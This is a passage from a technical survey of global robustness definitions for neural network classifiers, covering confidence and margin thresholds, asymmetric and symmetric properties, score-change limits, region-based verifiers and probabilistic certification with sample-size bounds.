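- Monotonicity means that raising a chosen feature never lowers the score, or never raises it. A page that runs more background threads, for instance, must not look safer as a result.
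- Stability means that changing a chosen feature by any amount moves the score by at most a constant $c$.
- The small neighbourhood property covers small changes to all features at once. It requires $|s(x)-s(x')|\le c\,\varepsilon$ whenever no feature differs by more than ε times its standard deviation.

To help enforce the high confidence property, they also trained the detector so that low-cost changes never lower the score by more than $\ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$, the score at which the logistic probability reaches τ. For τ = 0.98 this is $\ln 49\approx 3.89$, so a page that starts at or above that score still scores at least 0 after any low-cost changes.

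During training, a solver searches for a pair of inputs that violates a property. The training procedure then adjusts the detector to remove the violation with the smallest loss of accuracy, and the solver searches again. If the process succeeds, it ends with a proof that no violating pair exists. A detector of Twitter spam accounts that satisfied all five properties had a true positive rate 5.4% lower than a standard model with no guarantees, and a false positive rate 0.1% higher.

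### The asymmetric property

In 2024 Athavale and colleagues adapted the high confidence property to neural networks with any number of classes, and credited Chen and colleagues with the inspiration. They replaced the low-cost features with a limit on the distance between two inputs. With $\mathrm{conf}(x)$ for the confidence at $x$, their definition is

$$\forall x,x':\quad \|x-x'\|\le\varepsilon \ \wedge\ \mathrm{conf}(x)>\tau \;\Rightarrow\; F(x)=F(x').$$

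This is the asymmetric property, because the formula places a condition on the confidence of only one input. The formula covers every pair in both orders, so the labels must agree if either input has confidence above τ. Equivalently, the classifier must be locally robust with radius ε at every input whose confidence exceeds τ.

The exemption is unavoidable here because steps of size ε can connect any two inputs, so without it the network would have to give every input the same label. Athavale and colleagues assume that a continuous change to an input may legitimately change its class, and that confidence should be low where this happens. Confidence is at most 0.5 wherever two classes tie for the highest score. But if the scores change steeply, it can reach 0.99 a very short distance away, and a network that does this violates the property. To satisfy the property, a network must keep its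 confidence at or below τ for every input within ε of a change of label.

The original definition gives each feature its own tolerance and leaves open how the two inputs must be related. With a different relation, the same formula becomes a fairness requirement. For example, if two loan applicants differ in gender but match closely in everything else, the network must put both in the same class whenever its confidence for either one is above τ.

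### Converting confidence into a margin

Confidence is awkward to reason about because softmax contains exponentials. Verifiers can handle the margin more easily because it is the difference between two scores. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) proved the conversion between confidence and margin that later work uses. They needed it for a different task, showing that a pruned network gives the same answers as the original wherever the original has high confidence.

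The proof compares the two highest softmax probabilities. Call the highest $p$ and the second highest $q$. Softmax turns differences between scores into ratios between probabilities, so the margin equals $\ln(p/q)$. All the classes other than the winner share the remaining probability $1-p$, so $q$ is at most $1-p$, and therefore

$$\text{margin}=\ln\frac{p}{q}\;\ge\;\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A confidence above τ thus implies a margin above $\ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$. This bound is $\ln 3\approx1.10$ for τ = 0.75, 2.20 for τ = 0.9, and 4.60 for τ = 0.99. The scores 4.0, 2.5 and 1.0 from the earlier example give a confidence of 0.786, so the margin must be at least 1.30, and the actual margin is 1.5.

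With two classes the runner-up gets all the remaining probability, so $q=1-p$ and the implication also runs the other way. With more classes it does not, because many weak rivals can together hold a lot of probability. In the worst case all of them tie, and a margin $M$ among $m$ classes then gives a confidence of only

$$\frac{1}{1+(m-1)e^{-M}}.$$

With ten classes, a margin of $\ln 3$ guarantees a confidence of at least 0.25. Guaranteeing 0.75 requires a margin of $\ln 27\approx3.30$. Athavale and colleagues used softmax bounds of this kind in 2024, but the lower bound in their paper adds $\ln(m-1)$ where it should subtract it.

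A proof that covers every input with a margin above $\ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$ therefore also covers every input with a confidence above τ. It may also cover many inputs with a confidence of τ or less, so a network can fail the margin version and still satisfy the confidence version.

The conversion is useful only if τ is at least 0.5. Below that, the formula gives a negative margin, which rules out nothing. With three classes, for example, two can tie at a probability of 0.45 each. A threshold of 0.4 would not exempt that point, although it lies on the decision boundary.

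### The smallest margin that guarantees a stable answer

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen set their threshold on the margin from the start. They measure it separately for each class $c$, as the score of $c$ minus the highest score of any other class:

$$M_c(x)=s_c(x)-\max_{k\ne c}s_k(x).$$

This number is positive when the classifier answers $c$, and it then equals the ordinary margin. Let $P$ be the set of changes that an attacker or an accident might make to an input. The classifier is δ-globally robust for class $c$ if

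$$\forall x\;\;\forall \pi\in P:\quad M_c(x)\ge\delta\;\Rightarrow\;F(\pi(x))=c.$$

Only the original input needs a high margin. This makes sense for the perturbations under study, some of which are irreversible. For example, adding a second black square to an image cannot restore the part that the first one hid. If $P$ contains all changes of size up to ε, every change is reversible, and the definition applied to all classes is the asymmetric property with a margin in place of a confidence.

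Raising δ exempts more inputs, which makes the property easier to satisfy. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen therefore look for the lowest δ at which it holds, which they call the minimal globally robust bound. They compare this to finding the largest ε at which a classifier is locally robust around one input, rather than checking an ε chosen in advance. Athavale and colleagues also offer a way to find the lowest confidence threshold, using binary search.

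In the one-number classifier, the bound for the positive class equals ε. With ε = 1.5, an input of 1.5 can fall only to 0, which is still classified as positive, but any smaller positive input can become negative. For the negative class, any margin above 1.5 is enough, but 1.5 itself is not, because an input of −1.5 can reach 0 and become positive. A margin of 1.5 corresponds to a confidence of about 0.82.

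The Lipschitz constants of the previous section give an upper limit on this bound. A change of size ε can reduce the lead of class $c$ over class $k$ by at most $(K_c+K_k)\varepsilon$, so the minimal bound for $c$ is no higher than the largest of these products. In the one-number classifier, the constants are 1 and 0, and the limit is exactly 1.5. If every class has the same constant $K$, a GloRo Net returns ⊥ whenever the margin is at most $2K\varepsilon$. It is then an ordinary network with a margin threshold whose safety follows from the Lipschitz constant. A verifier that examines the network more closely may prove that a lower threshold is also safe.

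Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also define a targeted version for cases where some mistakes matter more than others. A designer might tolerate a change from "dog" to "cat" but not from "dog" to "truck". The targeted property rules out only changes to one chosen class, so each ordered pair of classes has its own bound. One of their examples is the margin above which a small black square at the centre of an image cannot turn a handwritten 2 into a 3.

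### Requiring confidence in both answers

In June 2026, Athavale and colleagues argued that the asymmetric property is often stricter than it needs to be. Suppose a network labels a picture "dog" with 95% confidence, and changing a few pixels changes the label to "cat" with 60% confidence. At a threshold of 80%, this pair of pictures violates the asymmetric property. But a system that rejects labels with less than 80% confidence, or refers them to a person, would not act on the "cat" label.

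They therefore proposed the symmetric property, which compares two labels only if both have high confidence:

$$\forall x,x':\quad \|x-x'\|\le\varepsilon \ \wedge\ \mathrm{conf}(x)>\tau\ \wedge\ \mathrm{conf}(x')>\tau \;\Rightarrow\; F(x)=F(x').$$

With τ = 0.75 and ε = 1.5, the one-number classifier satisfies the symmetric property but not the asymmetric one. Its confident inputs begin 1.10 from the boundary on either side, so a gap of about 2.20 separates the positive ones from the negative ones. The symmetric property holds because no permitted change can cross this gap. The asymmetric property fails because the classifier labels 1.1 "positive" with a confidence just above 0.75 and labels −0.4, which is 1.5 away, "negative" with a confidence of 0.60.

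At ε = 1.5, the symmetric property holds for every τ from about 0.68 upwards, whereas the asymmetric property requires a τ of at least about 0.82. Athavale and colleagues prove that any network with the asymmetric property at τ also has the symmetric property at τ and at every higher threshold. They use the pair 1.1 and −0.4 to show that the reverse does not hold.

### Two links between the definitions

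The symmetric property is the ⊥ definition of Leino and colleagues in another form. To derive this, take any network and build a second classifier from it:

$$F_\tau(x)=\begin{cases}F(x) & \text{if } \mathrm{conf}(x)>\tau,\\ \bot & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Two nearby inputs violate the ⊥ definition for $F_\tau$ exactly when both confidences exceed τ and the labels differ, which is what the symmetric property forbids. So $F$ has the symmetric property if and only if $F_\tau$ is ε-globally robust in the ⊥ sense. The earlier result about gaps then applies too, so on a connected input space, any path from a confident input of one class to a confident input of another must include a stretch at least ε long on which the confidence is τ or lower.

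The second derivation shows that if the input space is convex, the asymmetric property at ε implies the symmetric property at 2ε with the same τ. A space is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points, as a box of sensor readings does. The proof uses the same midpoint argument as for GloRo Nets. If $x$ and $x'$ are at most 2ε apart and both have confidence above τ, their midpoint $m$ lies within ε of each, so the asymmetric property gives $F(x)=F(m)=F(x')$, whatever the confidence at $m$.

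For the one-number classifier at τ = 0.75, the asymmetric property holds up to ε = 1.10 and the symmetric property up to exactly twice that, 2.20. A proof of the asymmetric property therefore establishes more than Athavale and colleagues state, which is that the symmetric property holds at the same ε.

The argument depends on convexity because the midpoint must be a valid input. Some pairs of inputs have no valid midpoint, such as two digital images whose pixels differ by a single brightness level or two applicants who differ in a categorical feature.

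The symmetric property does not imply the asymmetric one. Suppose the one-number classifier's first score becomes $10x$ for positive inputs and remains $x$ for negative ones. At τ = 0.75 the confident regions begin at 0.11 and −1.10, about 1.21 apart, so the symmetric property holds at ε = 1.2. The asymmetric property fails even at ε = 0.6, because 0.2 is classified as positive with a confidence of 0.88, and −0.4, which is 0.6 away, is classified as negative. The symmetric property requires only that the zone between two confident regions be wide enough, so the boundary may lie very close to one of them.

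### Which attacks each version rules out

The case for the symmetric property depends on how the system handles low-confidence answers. If the system rejects them or refers them to a person, the property guarantees that no change of size ε can turn one accepted answer into another. This holds only if the system's confidence threshold is at least as high as the one in the proof. If the proof covers confidences above 0.8 but the operator accepts answers at 0.7 or above, an attacker may still be able to switch between two accepted answers.

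The dog and cat example covers only an attack that starts from the high-confidence picture. Suppose the attacker starts from the other picture, which the network labels "cat" with 60% confidence and which would normally go to a person for review. The attacker changes a few pixels, the network now answers "dog" with 95% confidence, and the system accepts that answer. If the picture really shows a cat, the system has accepted an error instead of sending the picture for review. The symmetric property allows this because one of the two answers has low confidence. In the one-number classifier, the same attack changes −0.4 to 1.1.

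The asymmetric property rules this attack out. If an answer has a confidence above τ, every input within ε has the same label, so a small change cannot have altered it. This is a serious argument for the asymmetric property even in systems that reject low-confidence answers, the setting Athavale and colleagues designed the symmetric property for. The attack matters even if a label with 60% confidence was already unreliable, because it also removes the human review that was the reason for tolerating unreliable labels.

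The argument for the asymmetric property is even stronger when users act on every label. A spam filter that can only block or deliver a message will deliver one that it labels "not spam" with 51% confidence. An attacker who starts with a message the filter confidently recognises as spam therefore only needs to alter it enough to get that low-confidence label. The high confidence property of Chen and colleagues is asymmetric for the same purpose, since it requires the altered input to keep the label "malicious", whatever the confidence.

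Users who act on every label get only partial protection. At ε = 1.5 and τ = 0.82, the one-number classifier has the asymmetric property, yet it labels 0.3 "positive" and −0.3 "negative". Neither property prevents an attacker from lowering the confidence of a correct label. For example, an attacker may reduce the confidence of a correct "dog" label from 95% to 60%, and a cautious system would then refer the picture to a person.

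The verification method of Athavale and colleagues accepts a separate confidence threshold for each input of the pair, so a designer can also choose a property between these two. Equal thresholds give the symmetric property, and dropping the second gives the asymmetric one. Thresholds of 0.95 and 0.6 would suit a system that acts on any answer with confidence above 0.6 but needs to protect only those above 0.95. No small change to an input classified with confidence above 0.95 could then produce a different answer that the system would accept.

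### Reliance on the network's own confidence

All of these definitions use the network's own scores to decide which inputs are exempt. Teuber and colleagues acknowledge this reliance and point to research on calibration, which trains networks so that their confidence matches how often they are right. Calibration would make the threshold easier to interpret, but it is an average over a dataset, while a global property also covers inputs outside any dataset. For example, a network that is well calibrated on photographs can still assign a confidence of 0.99 to random noise.

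Noise can also raise the threshold that a proof requires. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's minimal bound covers both meaningful and meaningless images, so, as they point out, the guarantee includes every meaningful image with a high enough margin. But a single image of noise that changes class despite a high margin can raise the bound for all images, even if every photograph would be safe at a much lower one.

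Both properties also hold when no input has a confidence above τ, but then they protect no inputs. Athavale and colleagues warn of this risk in their 2026 paper. As a light check, they looked for at least one input above the threshold in each network and found one in all but ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system.

This can easily happen when a classifier has to satisfy several properties at once, as with the settings that Chen and colleagues chose for cryptojacking. They required stability for all seven features with a constant of 0.1, so changing all seven moves the score by at most 0.7. If the detector calls any page benign, that page scores below 0, so every page scores below 0.7, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.67 under the logistic function. Such a detector never reaches a probability of 0.98, so it satisfies the high confidence property without protecting any page.

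## Definitions that exempt no inputs

A definition of global robustness can apply to every input if it does not require every pair of close inputs to share a label. Katz and colleagues instead limited how much the scores may change between close inputs. Some fairness verifiers compare only inputs that have the same categorical features, and other researchers search for regions where a classifier is probably wrong. Each approach has drawbacks, and these definitions tend to reintroduce exemptions while describing them differently.

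### Limiting the change in scores

Katz and colleagues first proposed their limit in *Reluplex* (2017), the paper that introduced the solver they used on the ACAS Xu networks. Write $s_i(x)$ for the score of class $i$ and β for the largest permitted change. The property is

$$\forall x,x':\quad \|x-x'\|\le\varepsilon\;\Rightarrow\;|s_i(x)-s_i(x')|\le\beta\ \text{ for every class } i.$$

Two inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary do not violate this property if their scores are similar. Katz and colleagues saw this as an advantage over comparing labels. They also wanted a single ε and a single β for the whole input space, or a chosen region of it, to avoid picking a separate ε for each input.

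The one-number classifier, with scores $x$ and 0, satisfies the property at ε = 1 with β = 1. It labels 0.4 "positive" and −0.4 "negative", but the first score differs by only 0.8 between them. The walk used in the impossibility proof sets a minimum for β here instead of producing a contradiction. The score rises by 6 in six steps from −3 to 3, so at least one step changes it by 1 or more.

For global robustness, *Reluplex* requires only that each output change by no more than a set amount, β. The one-number classifier satisfies this definition, and so does any network with a Lipschitz constant $K$ for its scores if β is at least $K\varepsilon$. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Global Robustness Verification Networks*, are therefore wrong to dismiss the definition because inputs near the boundary cannot satisfy it, and to conclude that "no network can satisfy this definition". Their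 objection does apply to the direct definition, which compares labels, as *Reluplex* does in its definition of local robustness.

If anything, the property is too easy to satisfy. Dividing all of a network's scores by 100 changes none of its labels, but it makes the smallest β that satisfies the property 100 times smaller. A value of β therefore means little unless compared with the network's margins.

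Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen object, as do Izza and Marques-Silva, that users want a classifier's label to stay the same, which a limit on score changes does not capture. If two scores change from 2.0 and 1.9 to 1.9 and 2.0, each moves by only 0.1 but the label changes. Conversely, scores of 10 and 0 can become 14 and 2 without changing the label, so a network may violate the limit even where its labels are stable.

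There is a partial reply to the objection, because a limit on score changes does guarantee the label of any input whose margin is above 2β. The proof works as it does for GloRo Nets, with β in place of $K_i\varepsilon$. If class $j$ has the highest score at such an input $x$ and $i$ is any rival, then for every $x'$ within ε of $x$,

$$s_j(x')\;\ge\; s_j(x)-\beta\;>\; s_i(x)+\beta\;\ge\; s_i(x').$$

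The classifier therefore assigns class $j$ to $x'$ too. It is δ-globally robust, as Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen define the term, for every δ above 2β.

In general, a margin threshold smaller than 2β is not enough. For a classifier with scores $x$ and $-x$, each score moves by at most ε, so β = ε. At $x=\varepsilon$ the margin is 2β, and a change of size ε can bring it to zero. For the one-number classifier, the rule is stricter than necessary because only one of the scores moves. With ε = 1, it protects only inputs more than 2 from the boundary, although a distance of more than 1 would be enough.

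The property therefore covers every input, but it guarantees stable labels only for inputs with a large enough margin. Low-margin inputs are again exempt, and β determines the size of the exemption, which the specification does not state. This objection does not apply to networks whose scores are used directly, such as a controller that outputs a steering angle, because they assign no labels.

The property is also hard to check. Reluplex saves time by identifying neurons that stay on or stay off for all the inputs under study. It can identify many such neurons when the inputs come from a small neighbourhood, but few when they span the whole input space. Checking global robustness also requires a second copy of the network, which doubles the number of neurons. Katz and colleagues could therefore check it only on networks with a few dozen nodes.

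For the time being, they recommended limiting score changes only around chosen inputs. They tried this on five inputs to one ACAS Xu network, with ε = 0.018. Three inputs passed at β = 0.01, four at 0.02 and all five at 0.03. The slowest check took more than ten hours on one machine and about two and a half hours on five. This local version keeps the advantage near boundaries but covers only the regions around the chosen inputs. Later verifiers, including the branch-and-bound verifier of 2026, returned to the global form.

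### Comparing inputs only within a category

A definition can also cover every input but leave out some pairs of inputs. Athavale and colleagues describe two fairness verifiers, one by Khedr and colleagues and one by Biswas and colleagues, that split the input space by its categorical features and never compare inputs from different parts.

Small steps still connect the inputs within a part, so the class can depend only on the categorical features. Images have no categorical features, so they all fall into a single part, and the property is still impossible to satisfy.

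The fairness requirement that Athavale and colleagues attribute to these verifiers has the same consequence. It divides an input into sensitive features $x_s$, such as gender, and the remaining features $x_n$:

$$\forall x,x':\quad \|x_n-x'_n\|\le\varepsilon\ \wedge\ x_s\ne x'_s\;\Rightarrow\;F(x)=F(x').$$

Suppose a bank's network uses gender, income and type of employment, and ε allows incomes to differ by 1,000. A woman who earns 20,000 must get the same answer as a man who earns 21,000 in the same type of employment. He must get the same answer as a woman who earns 22,000, and after forty such steps, a woman who earns 60,000 must get that answer too. Income therefore can't affect the decision. Type of employment still can, as long as a difference in it counts as more than ε.

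If ε is zero for income, the chain can't change income, because every step must leave it unchanged. The property then only requires that gender not affect the answer. This is a sensible requirement, but it still allows small changes in income to change the answer.

Splitting the input space also gives wrong results for some pairs of inputs. Athavale and colleagues give the example of two low-confidence inputs in the same part, on either side of a class boundary. The verifiers report this pair as a violation, although a change of class there may be legitimate. The verifiers miss a second pair, which includes a high-confidence input, because its two inputs are in different parts.

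### Searching for misplaced regions

Sun and colleagues call a network globally robust if its input space contains no adversarial examples, meaning inputs that the network misclassifies. A change of label at the true border between two classes is therefore allowed. Because nobody has a formula for that border, Sun and colleagues look for regions whose shape suggests an error.

Sun and colleagues find such regions using the structure of ReLU networks. Each hidden neuron either passes its value on or outputs zero, and an activation pattern lists which neurons do which. For a fixed pattern, the scores are linear functions of the input, so a set of linear inequalities describes all inputs that have this pattern and receive a given class. They illustrate this with a one-layer network that takes two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, and passes $x_1$ to its first neuron and $x_0$ to its second. The network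 assigns the first class if the first neuron's output is higher. The region for that class is $x_1>x_0>0$ when both neurons are active and $x_1>0>x_0$ when only the first is active.

The next step is to link regions of the same class that touch. A group of linked regions forms a component, and each component or region has a "limiting ball", centred on its centre of gravity and just large enough to contain it. Sun and colleagues measure distance by the largest change to any single number, so the ball is really a box with equal sides. They then define two kinds of adversarial region:

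- A small isolated component is one whose limiting ball has a radius below a chosen value $R$.
- A protruding region is one whose class fills less than a chosen share $r$ of the region's own limiting ball, unless it belongs to a small isolated component.

On inputs from −3 to 3, the one-number classifier has one positive region, from 0 to 3. Its limiting ball has radius 1.5 and is entirely positive. The classifier therefore passes if $R$ is at most 1.5, even though 0.1 and −0.1 get different labels. If the classifier also labelled the numbers from −2.01 to −2 "positive", they would form an isolated component with radius 0.005, and a search with $R=0.04$ would flag that component.

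The definitions don't need to exempt any inputs because they never compare neighbouring inputs. But they rely on the shape of a region, which is not a reliable sign that the network classifies it correctly. They accept a large region where the network is always wrong and reject a small region that a rare class actually occupies.

The test for protruding regions also gives odd results in high dimensions. A Euclidean ball fills 52% of the smallest box around it in three dimensions, 16% in five and about four millionths in sixteen. With $r=0.2$, the value Sun and colleagues use, an almost perfectly round region would count as protruding in five or more dimensions, unless its class also filled other parts of the box.

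### The Sliding Door Network

A network with $n$ ReLU neurons can have up to $2^n$ activation patterns, too many to list. Sun and colleagues therefore designed the Sliding Door Network, which has far fewer. It divides each layer's neurons into groups of equal size. The first group whose values are all positive is the active door, and the network multiplies its values by a constant (2 in the experiments). The first group whose values are all negative is the inactive door, and the network sets its values to zero. All other groups pass through unchanged.

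A layer's pattern depends only on the positions of its two doors, so a layer with $m$ groups has $m^2+m+1$ patterns, including those in which one or both doors are missing. Their smallest network for the MNIST digits has 16 groups of four neurons in one layer and 12 groups of two in the next. That gives 273 × 157 = 42,861 patterns, compared with up to $2^{88}$, or about $3\times10^{26}$, for a ReLU network of the same size.

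The design reduces accuracy. Four Sliding Door Networks classified between 95.1% and 95.5% of MNIST digits correctly, compared with 97.8% to 98.3% for ordinary networks of the same sizes. The number of errors more than doubled, though Sun and colleagues call the loss of accuracy acceptable.

The doors also make the network discontinuous. Suppose a group has the values 3 and −0.001, and no earlier group is all positive. If a tiny change to the input raises the second value to 0.001, the group becomes the active door and its first output jumps from 3 to 6. Because an arbitrarily small change can shift the scores by a fixed amount, the network in general has no Lipschitz constant. The architecture was built for verifying global robustness, but it lacks the smoothness that GloRo Nets depend on.

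Once the patterns are listed, Sun and colleagues use sampling to estimate which regions touch and how large they are. They test random points near each region's edges to find its neighbours, and estimate its centre, radius and volume from random points inside it. Sampling can miss a region's farthest point, which makes the radius too small, and a missed neighbour can make a connected region look isolated. The method can therefore find suspicious regions but cannot prove that none exist, although Sun and colleagues present it as formal verification.

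Sun and colleagues ran only small tests. They shrank the MNIST images to 4 × 4 pixels and found protruding regions that contained images classified as 2 beside similar ones that the network correctly recognised as 0, 4, 6, 8 or 9. They also trained a network on a two-dimensional dataset to which they had added a small patch of "noise" with the wrong label, and the search found adversarial regions that readers can check on a plot. No network passed the test in any experiment. Sun and colleagues had dismissed the definition in *Reluplex*, so they described their work as the first to verify global robustness and did not compare it with any other verifier.

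### Regions near a boundary

Later work developed this method under the name DeepGlobal. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Using Z3 for Formal Modeling and Verification of FNN Global Robustness*, replaced the test of shape with one of nearness to a decision boundary. Let $H(y)$ be the class that a human expert would give to $y$. An input $x$ lies in an adversarial dangerous region if

$$\exists y,\ i\ne j:\quad \|x-y\|\le\varepsilon,\quad s_i(y)=s_j(y)\ge s_k(y)\ \text{for all other } k,\quad H(y)=i.$$

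In words, $x$ is close to an input $y$ that has a clear meaning to a person but for which the network does not clearly favor either of two classes. Requiring $y$ to have a clear meaning excludes boundaries that run through noise, so a network whose boundaries all ran through noise would have no dangerous regions. This is another exemption, based on an input's meaning instead of the network's confidence.

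A human expert cannot judge every image for a solver, so Zhang and colleagues use a substitute. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. They average the codes of all training images in a class and decode the average into a prototype, such as a typical 7. Any image within a chosen radius of the prototype counts as meaningful. This will miss some genuine digits written in an unusual way and may admit some meaningless images. They also propose using several prototypes per class, which would miss fewer of these digits.

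For each activation pattern in turn, the solver Z3 looks for an input that has the pattern, gives two chosen classes the same top score, and lies near the prototype. Zhang and colleagues found such inputs for handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. They first searched each class's boundary with the next class in the list, and tried another boundary if the solver ran out of time. The search shows that dangerous regions exist but does not find all of them.

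They suggest that enough boundary inputs would identify every dangerous region. Finitely many examples cannot establish that on their own, since a boundary usually contains infinitely many inputs. The scores in a Sliding Door Network can also jump from 5 and 3 to 3 and 5 without ever being equal, so the label changes without a tie. The definition does not cover these jumps, and a search for ties cannot find them.

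### The sceptics' case

Izza and Marques-Silva consider several ways to get around the impossibility proof and find none satisfactory. They regard efforts to certify robustness as futile.

One option is to require robustness only on a finite set of inputs. They reply that if all inputs were known in advance, nobody would need a machine-learning model. They object similarly to DeepSafe, a tool that guarantees robustness within particular regions of the input space. They also object to guarantees based on the probable distribution of inputs, arguing that researchers must infer the distribution from a negligible part of the space and that an unlikely input can still occur. They add that solvers treat all inputs as possible, and they know of no clear way to make solvers account for a distribution.

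They were more hopeful about explicitly ruling out impossible inputs, such as a record that describes an elderly person but gives a young age. They knew of no robustness research that had done this and left it for future work. Such constraints help only if they create gaps wider than ε between the classes.

Izza and Marques-Silva's argument against certification depends on how one reads a definition by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter. That definition calls a classifier certifiably robust if, for any input, one can easily guarantee a constant prediction within "some set around" it. Izza and Marques-Silva take this to mean a ball of the same radius ε around every input, which is impossible. But the wording allows the set to depend on the input, and on that reading their proof rules out only a common radius. In the one-number classifier, for example, the label is constant in any ball around a nonzero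 input $x$ with radius below $|x|$.

They regard the ⊥ output as changing the problem from checking a finished classifier to training one for robustness. They do not discuss confidence thresholds, and they list the work of Chen and colleagues among papers that use the direct definition, even though that work's high-confidence property exempts all low-confidence inputs. Their proof does not refute definitions relaxed by a ⊥ output or by a confidence threshold.

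They also ran an experiment on 13 networks with binary weights and activations, trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10. For each network, a solver found two inputs that differed in a single feature and received different labels, taking between 0.24 seconds and just over two and a half minutes. It found pairs with a small change to all features even faster. These results show that the solver is fast, but they don't measure the quality of the networks, since every network that uses two classes has such pairs. On MNIST, the "small" change was also as large as 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the networks rounded each pixel so coarsely that a change below 0.61 would have had no effect.

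Izza and Marques-Silva still see robustness tools as useful for explaining individual predictions. The method starts with all features of an input fixed and frees them one at a time. If freeing a feature allows the tool to find a different label within ε, the method fixes that feature again. The features that stay fixed are sufficient for the prediction within ε. The method depends on the tool being right when it reports that no different label exists near that input, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that any report of local robustness is necessarily incorrect.

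### When a change of label is justified

A network may also be right to change its answer. If someone alters a few pixels of a handwritten 0 so that it could also pass for a 6, either answer is reasonable. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, measured how often this happens in checks of local robustness. They allow an image to have several acceptable labels, and call a counterexample a false positive if the network's new label is acceptable for the altered image.

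Afzal and colleagues approximated human judgement with nine other networks for MNIST and thirteen for CIFAR-10, and accepted a label if about 30% of these networks agreed on it. For one MNIST network at ε = 0.03, a verifier found 695 counterexamples, of which 48 were false positives by this test. The researchers then inspected the images themselves, removing some false positives and adding others, which brought the total to 79, or 11.4%. (They report 12.86%, which does not match their counts.) For a CIFAR-10 network the corresponding figure was 35 out of 615, or 5.7%.

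They then changed the property so that the network could give any label the jury accepted for the original image. For the MNIST network, the share of false positives among the new counterexamples fell to 3.2%, but the number of images the verifier could prove robust rose only from 294 to 307 out of about 1,000. Ambiguity therefore causes some false alarms but explains few of this network's failures.

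A global version would need a set of acceptable labels for every input, including noise. The impossibility proof would then no longer apply, because a band of inputs for which both A and B are acceptable can separate the two classes. For the one-number classifier at ε = 1, both labels would have to be acceptable for every input from −1 to 1. This band is as wide as the ⊥ region needed to make every classified input locally robust, but its position depends on what the inputs mean, not on the network's scores.

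## Guarantees for likely inputs only

Global robustness can also be defined in terms of probability. A classifier is then globally robust if an input of the kind it will receive in use is unlikely to lie within ε of an input that it classifies differently. Inputs near a decision boundary count as failures, but the classifier still meets the definition if they are rare enough.

Whether the one-number classifier meets a guarantee for likely inputs only depends on how its inputs are distributed. At ε = 1.5 and τ = 0.75, it violates the asymmetric property, which requires stable answers around every confident input, because inputs between 1.10 and 1.5 from the boundary are confident but not robust. If inputs are spread evenly between −3 and 3, about 21% of the confident ones fail. If they are spread evenly between −30 and 30, only 1.4% do, so the classifier meets a definition that tolerates 2%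 failures only in the second case.

In *gRoMA*, Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) defend probabilistic guarantees by pointing to engineering practice, where a safety-critical system can be acceptable if dangerous inputs are sufficiently unlikely. These guarantees are also much easier to establish, because a random sample of local checks replaces a proof about the whole input space.

### A probability for confident inputs

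*Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) gives the most complete version. It starts from a robustness oracle, a procedure that takes an input $x$ and returns the distance $\mathrm{rob}(x)$ to the nearest input with a different class. An exact verifier can serve as the oracle, but it needs a lot of computation for each input. An attack can also serve as the oracle, in which case the distance returned is to the closest counterexample it finds.

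Let $X$ be a random input from the data distribution. A classifier is approximately globally robust if

$$\Pr\big(\mathrm{rob}(X)<\varepsilon \;\big|\; \mathrm{conf}(X)\ge\tau\big)<\alpha,$$

where α is the failure rate that the user tolerates among confident inputs. Since the evidence is a random sample, there is also a small probability, γ, that the sample was misleading and the certificate is wrong. This is the "probably" in the title, and α is the "approximately".

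### Why a few thousand samples are enough

Blohm and colleagues reduce each input to two numbers, its robustness and its confidence. An image with thousands of pixels becomes a point in a plane. A counterexample for given values of ε and τ is a point in the region

$$R(\varepsilon,\tau)=\{(r,c):\ r<\varepsilon \text{ and } c\ge\tau\}.$$

With confidence on the horizontal axis and robustness on the vertical one, this is everything below and to the right of a corner.

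For one region chosen in advance, the calculation is short. If the region has probability at least α, then $s$ independent samples all miss it with probability at most $(1-\alpha)^s$. For α = 0.01, 459 samples bring this below 0.01. But a user will want to see the sample before choosing ε and τ, and among infinitely many regions some likely one may have escaped the sample by luck. The sample therefore has to hit every region of probability α or more at the same time. A set of points that does so is a net. (Computer scientists call it an ε-net, with ε in the role of α.)

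The sample size needed for a net depends on how flexible the regions are, which the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures. This is the size of the largest set of points from which the regions can pick out every subset. For these corner regions it is 2. For example, if one point has confidence 0.8 and robustness 0.1, and another has confidence 0.95 and robustness 0.3, there are corner regions that contain only the first point, only the second, both, and neither. No set of three points works, because any corner region that contains the least confident point and the most robust point also contains the third, which is at least as confident as the least confident point and no more robust than the most robust one.

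The proof that a random sample forms a net imagines a second sample of the same size $s$. If the first sample misses some region of probability α, the second will probably put at least $s\alpha/2$ points in it. But the two samples are interchangeable, so we can also pool the $2s$ points and deal them randomly into two halves. The chance that all of those $s\alpha/2$ points land in the second half is at most $2^{-s\alpha/2}$. Regions with VC dimension $d$ can pick out at most $(2s)^d$ different subsets of the pool, so the total chance of failure is at most $(2s)^d\,2^{-s\alpha/2}$, divided by a correction close to 1 for the word "probably". Requiring this to be at most γ gives

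$$s\;\ge\;\frac{2}{\alpha\ln 2}\Big(\ln\frac1\gamma+d\ln(2s)-\ln\big(1-e^{-s\alpha/8}\big)\Big).$$

Since $s$ appears on both sides, one solves this numerically. With α = γ = 0.01 and $d=2$, the smallest solution is 6,824. At that value the bracket is 4.605 + 19.043 + 0.0002 = 23.648, and multiplying by 288.54 gives 6,823.4. Choosing ε and τ afterwards thus requires about fifteen times as many samples as fixing a single pair in advance. The formula does not depend on the number of pixels, classes or parameters, although these affect how long each call to the oracle takes.

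### Avoiding an empty guarantee

If no sampled input is both confident and fragile, the net shows that such inputs have probability below α. This bound is weaker than what the definition requires. For example, if only 0.5% of inputs reach the confidence threshold, a limit of 1% is satisfied even if none of those inputs is robust.

Blohm and colleagues therefore also bound the probability of being confident from below. If at least a share $p$ of inputs reach the threshold, the failure rate among them is below $\alpha/p$. The same sample supplies this bound. Sort its confidences from lowest to highest and take as the highest permitted threshold the one at rank $i$, where

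$$i< s(1-p)-\sqrt{2s(1-p)\ln(1/\gamma)}.$$

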